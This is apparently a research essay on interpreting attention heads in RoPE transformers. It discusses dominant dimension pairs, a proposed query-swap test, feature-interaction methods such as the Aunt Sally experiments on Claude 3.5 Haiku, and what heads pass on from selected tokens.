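If a head doesn't rotate its keys, a change of coordinates can mix all its dimensions without changing its scores. Under RoPE, any change of coordinates that preserves the head's scores also preserves every pair's score, so pairs are well-defined units. Single dimensions are still ambiguous, because turning all the query and key arrows within a pair by the same angle can change how much each dimension contributes without changing the pair's score. For example, with a query arrow (2, 0) and a key arrow (3, 0), the first dimension contributes 6 to the score and the second contributes nothing. Turning both arrows by 45° gives about (1.41, 1.41) and (2.12, 2.12), so each dimension contributes 3 and the pair score is still 6. Two heads that differed only in this way would behave identically, but a method that ranks single dimensions would treat them differently.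 This ambiguity and the dependence on absolute position help explain why selection by single dimensions failed when Wang and colleagues tried it.

Baichuan-13B doesn't rotate its keys, yet in some of its heads a few single dimensions agree with the full head far better than the rest. This is probably because training can favour certain coordinates even when the scores don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Common training algorithms such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately, which gives the original axes a special role. One could check this by applying the same random rotation to all the queries and keys of a Baichuan head, which changes no score, and measuring agreement again. The strong dimensions would almost certainly fade, because their strength depends on the coordinates. In a RoPE head, such a rotation would mix the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates and change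 the scores.

The results for models without RoPE in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* are consistent with this explanation. Without rotation, there is no reason for the important dimensions to come first or last, so removing dimensions from either end is a poor way to find them.

A more serious objection is that a pair can be mathematically well defined without being a unit the model uses. One meaningful pattern may be spread over many pairs, or even several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into small components with specialised functions, and finds that in attention layers these components usually span more than one head. This was true even for attending to the previous token, which a single head might be expected to handle.

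Pairs can be useful even if they don't have separate meanings. Their scores add up exactly to the full-head score, and each pair's score is the same in any coordinates that preserve the head's behaviour. A researcher can start from this exact breakdown and look for patterns that combine pairs, including pairs from different heads.

### Predicting a selection is not causing it

A pair's score is part of the full-head score, so it always has some influence, but contextual agreement doesn't measure how much. Suppose one pair gives four tokens scores of 5, 4, 0 and 0, while another gives them 0.05, 0.04, 0 and 0. If the rest of the head scores the four tokens equally, both pairs have the same top two tokens as the full head. Yet deleting the weaker pair would change almost nothing. It agrees with the head because it responds to the same tokens as the stronger pair, which determines the selection.

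*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about attention weights in general. Patterns in a trained model can suggest an explanation, but confirming it requires changing something inside the model and observing the effect.

Removing pairs is one such intervention, and it has shown that retrieval heads need their slow pairs. But removal also shrinks the differences between scores and can give the head inputs unlike any it saw in training. Swapping parts of two real queries would be a gentler test:

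1. Write two prompts with the same long context, followed by different questions of the same length. For example, the context could mention a key in a red box and a coin in a blue box, and the questions could ask where each object is.
2. Run both prompts and record each head's query at the last token. Rank the context tokens and call the two top-K sets T_key and T_coin. The keys of the context are the same in both runs, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones.
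3. Build a hybrid query with the dominant pairs from the coin question and all other pairs from the key question.
4. Rank the context tokens again with the hybrid query, and measure how far the selection has moved:

$$\text{share moved}=\frac{|\,\mathrm{Top}_K(\text{hybrid})\cap(T_{\text{coin}}\setminus T_{\text{key}})\,|}{|\,T_{\text{coin}}\setminus T_{\text{key}}\,|}$$

Here T_coin ∖ T_key contains the tokens that the head selects for the coin question but not for the key question. The result is 1 if the hybrid query selects all of them and 0 if it selects none. Sinks and other tokens that the head selects for both questions don't count, which avoids a major weakness of contextual agreement. One should also try the opposite hybrid, and repeat the test with 16 random pairs and with the 16 slowest.

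The swap can fail even when agreement is perfect. In this example, the head selects one token, and each cell gives the scores of "red" and "blue" in that order:

| Query | Dominant pairs | Other pairs | Full head | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key question | 4, 1 | 5, 1 | 9, 2 | red |
| Coin question | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 9 | blue |
| Hybrid | 1, 4 | 5, 1 | 6, 5 | red |

The dominant pairs select the right token for both questions, so their agreement is 1. But when the dominant pairs come from the coin question and the other pairs come from the key question, the head still selects "red" because the other pairs slightly outweigh the dominant ones.

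Nobody seems to have run this test on FASA's pairs. Running a model with FASA is already an intervention, because the other 48 pairs no longer affect which tokens are selected. Since the model scores almost as well on LongBench as it does with the full cache, the dominant pairs must be able to select tokens well enough by themselves for those tasks. But FASA would also work perfectly in the example above, where the other pairs normally have the stronger influence. Its success therefore doesn't show how much the dominant pairs determine selection in the intact head, which a swap would show.

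### Which features do the pairs match?

Even a successful swap would show only where a match happens. Explaining a selection also requires knowing which features match, such as "a name is needed" in the query and "this is a name" in the key.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a model's vectors as sums of a few active features. If the token sending the query has features f_i with strengths a_i, and the token supplying the key has features g_j with strengths b_j, the score is

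$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms},$$

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one query feature and one key feature add to the score.

Kamath and colleagues applied their method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The heads that retrieved "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the key for "Sally", in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This result identifies a feature and shows that it affects the model's output, which a list of dominant pairs can't do.

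*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of interactions in this method can grow with the square of the number of features, so 100 active features on each side give 10,000 terms to examine. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without RoPE, and note that RoPE's rotation adds positional information that the features don't contain.

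Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, don't need an autoencoder, but they have to choose a feature in advance. They collect keys that match the query on this feature and keys that don't, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathrm{mean}(q k^{\top}\mid \text{match}) - \mathrm{mean}(q k^{\top}\mid \text{no match}).$$

If the two groups differ only in the chosen feature, everything else cancels out. A standard decomposition of ΔC then shows how many directions the head uses to match that feature.

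In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, heads that pick out items of a requested category used one direction for each category, such as fruits or animals. The experiments also covered nine heads that find which of nine boxes contains a given object. These heads usually used two or three directions to match the object's place in the list, and nine or ten to match the object itself.

Lee and colleagues also ran the existing experiment closest to the proposed swap, in which they exchanged components between the keys of two tokens. Exchanging the components for both place and object moved most of the attention from the correct box to another, while exchanging random directions had a negligible effect. In the category heads, exchanging five directions moved only some of the attention. The heads evidently use other features too, and part of the scores remains unexplained.

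A single pair has only two dimensions, so nine directions need at least five pairs. FASA's 16 pairs have more than enough dimensions to contain all nine directions, but nobody has checked whether they do. One could check by measuring the share of each direction's squared length that lies in the dominant pairs and comparing it with the 25% average expected for 16 randomly chosen pairs.

### How many features fit in a plane?

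A plane can hold many alternatives if each token has only one of them. Suppose every token belongs to one of n categories, and a head assigns them n evenly spaced directions. A query for one category has a cosine of 1 with a matching key, and of cos(360°/n) with a key from the nearest wrong category. The ranking is correct for any n, but the gap shrinks quickly. The last column gives the product of the query and key norms needed for a lead of 5 after division by √128:

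| Categories | Cosine with nearest wrong category | Norm product needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 193 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 743 |
| 64 | 0.995 | about 11,700 |

Rotation makes this harder. With 16 categories, the directions are 22.5° apart, so a rotation of more than 11.25° brings a wrong category closer to the query than the right one. At base 500,000, pair 48 rotates that far in about 3,700 tokens, assuming that matching query and key directions line up at distance zero.

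If features can occur together in any combination, a plane has room for only two that don't interfere. Kamath and colleagues found two such features when Haiku had to complete the name "Aunt Mary Sue". One interaction matched the token after "Mary" and the other matched the name of an aunt or uncle, with little interaction between the two features. A single pair of dimensions could keep them apart by placing them at right angles, but only while the pair has barely rotated. After a rotation of 30°, each matching feature keeps 87% of its original contribution, while the unwanted interactions between the two grow to 50% of that contribution. A head that combines several features over long distances therefore probably needs several slowly rotating pairs.

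### Directions taken from the head's own weights

Another approach, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), splits the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights into its singular directions, which come in pairs, one for the query and one for the key. It also splits each token's vector into the contributions of earlier parts of the model. For a given case of attention, it removes the most influential combinations of contribution and direction until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed parts are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and most use a single direction.

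A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted text that strongly activates the signal better than it fitted random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M, and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. A description only had to do better than chance to pass, so one that passed could still be vague or incomplete.

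Singular directions don't fit well with rotation. Franco and colleagues show that a single matrix works for all distances if one rotates the tokens' vectors first. The total score is then correct, but one singular direction's contribution can depend on the tokens' absolute positions, for the same reason a single coordinate's can. This may partly explain why fewer descriptions passed in Pythia and Gemma, which use RoPE, than in GPT-2, which doesn't, although the models differ in other ways too. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) also notes that singular directions are always at right angles to each other, so several of them can match separate features only if those features are nearly at right angles too.

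Franco and colleagues' results also show why knowing where a head looks for a match isn't enough. In their test sentences, two people go somewhere, one gives the other something, and the model has to name the recipient. One GPT-2 head finds the recipient whichever name comes first. If the recipient's name comes second, the head relies on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair"; otherwise, it uses more general clues from the sentence structure. In a RoPE model, a head could change its method like this without changing its dominant pairs.

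Still, finding the dominant pairs doesn't require an autoencoder, a list of possible features or a judge model. The pairs can also make the other methods easier to use, since a researcher can apply Kamath and colleagues' formula to them alone. The number of feature interactions stays the same, but many could become negligible. If a few large interactions explained most of the differences between tokens' scores, the researcher would know which features the head matches, as well as which pairs it uses to match them.

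### What happens to the selected tokens

A head selects tokens and also passes on information from their value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate and which play no part in choosing the dominant pairs. This information can differ from what got the token selected. In the Aunt Sally example, the head attends to "Sally" partly because it is an aunt's name, but the useful information is which name it is. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* likewise warns that the features that matter for a head's output may not be those that determine its attention.

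Two heads can select the same token and support opposite answers. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and in another prompt whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they don't. The first kind turns the information from "banana" into a sign that the statement is plausible, and the second turns it into a sign that something is wrong. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries made the first kind attend less to "banana" and the second kind more, and the answer changed from yes to no.

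A head can also transform what it passes on, and even a perfect account of which tokens it selects would not explain that transformation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes heads that help a model find opposites. They attend to a token because it carries features related to "large" and "opposite", and their value and output weights then turn the representation of "large" into that of "small".

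Explaining why a head selects certain tokens is arguably harder than explaining what it does with them. Once the attention weights are known, the head's output is a weighted sum of the values, so tracing what each token contributes is fairly simple. Kamath and colleagues' earlier method did this by treating the weights as constants. For the Aunt Sally prompt, it showed that information moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended there. Dominant pairs could help explain why.

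The swap test could cover both halves if the model continued its computation with the hybrid queries. In the box example, one would check whether the answer changes from "red" to "blue" along with the selected tokens. Swapping the queries of many heads at once would be best, because other heads may compensate for a change in one. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of such compensation in the Aunt Sally experiment. When they held the attention of all other heads constant, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.
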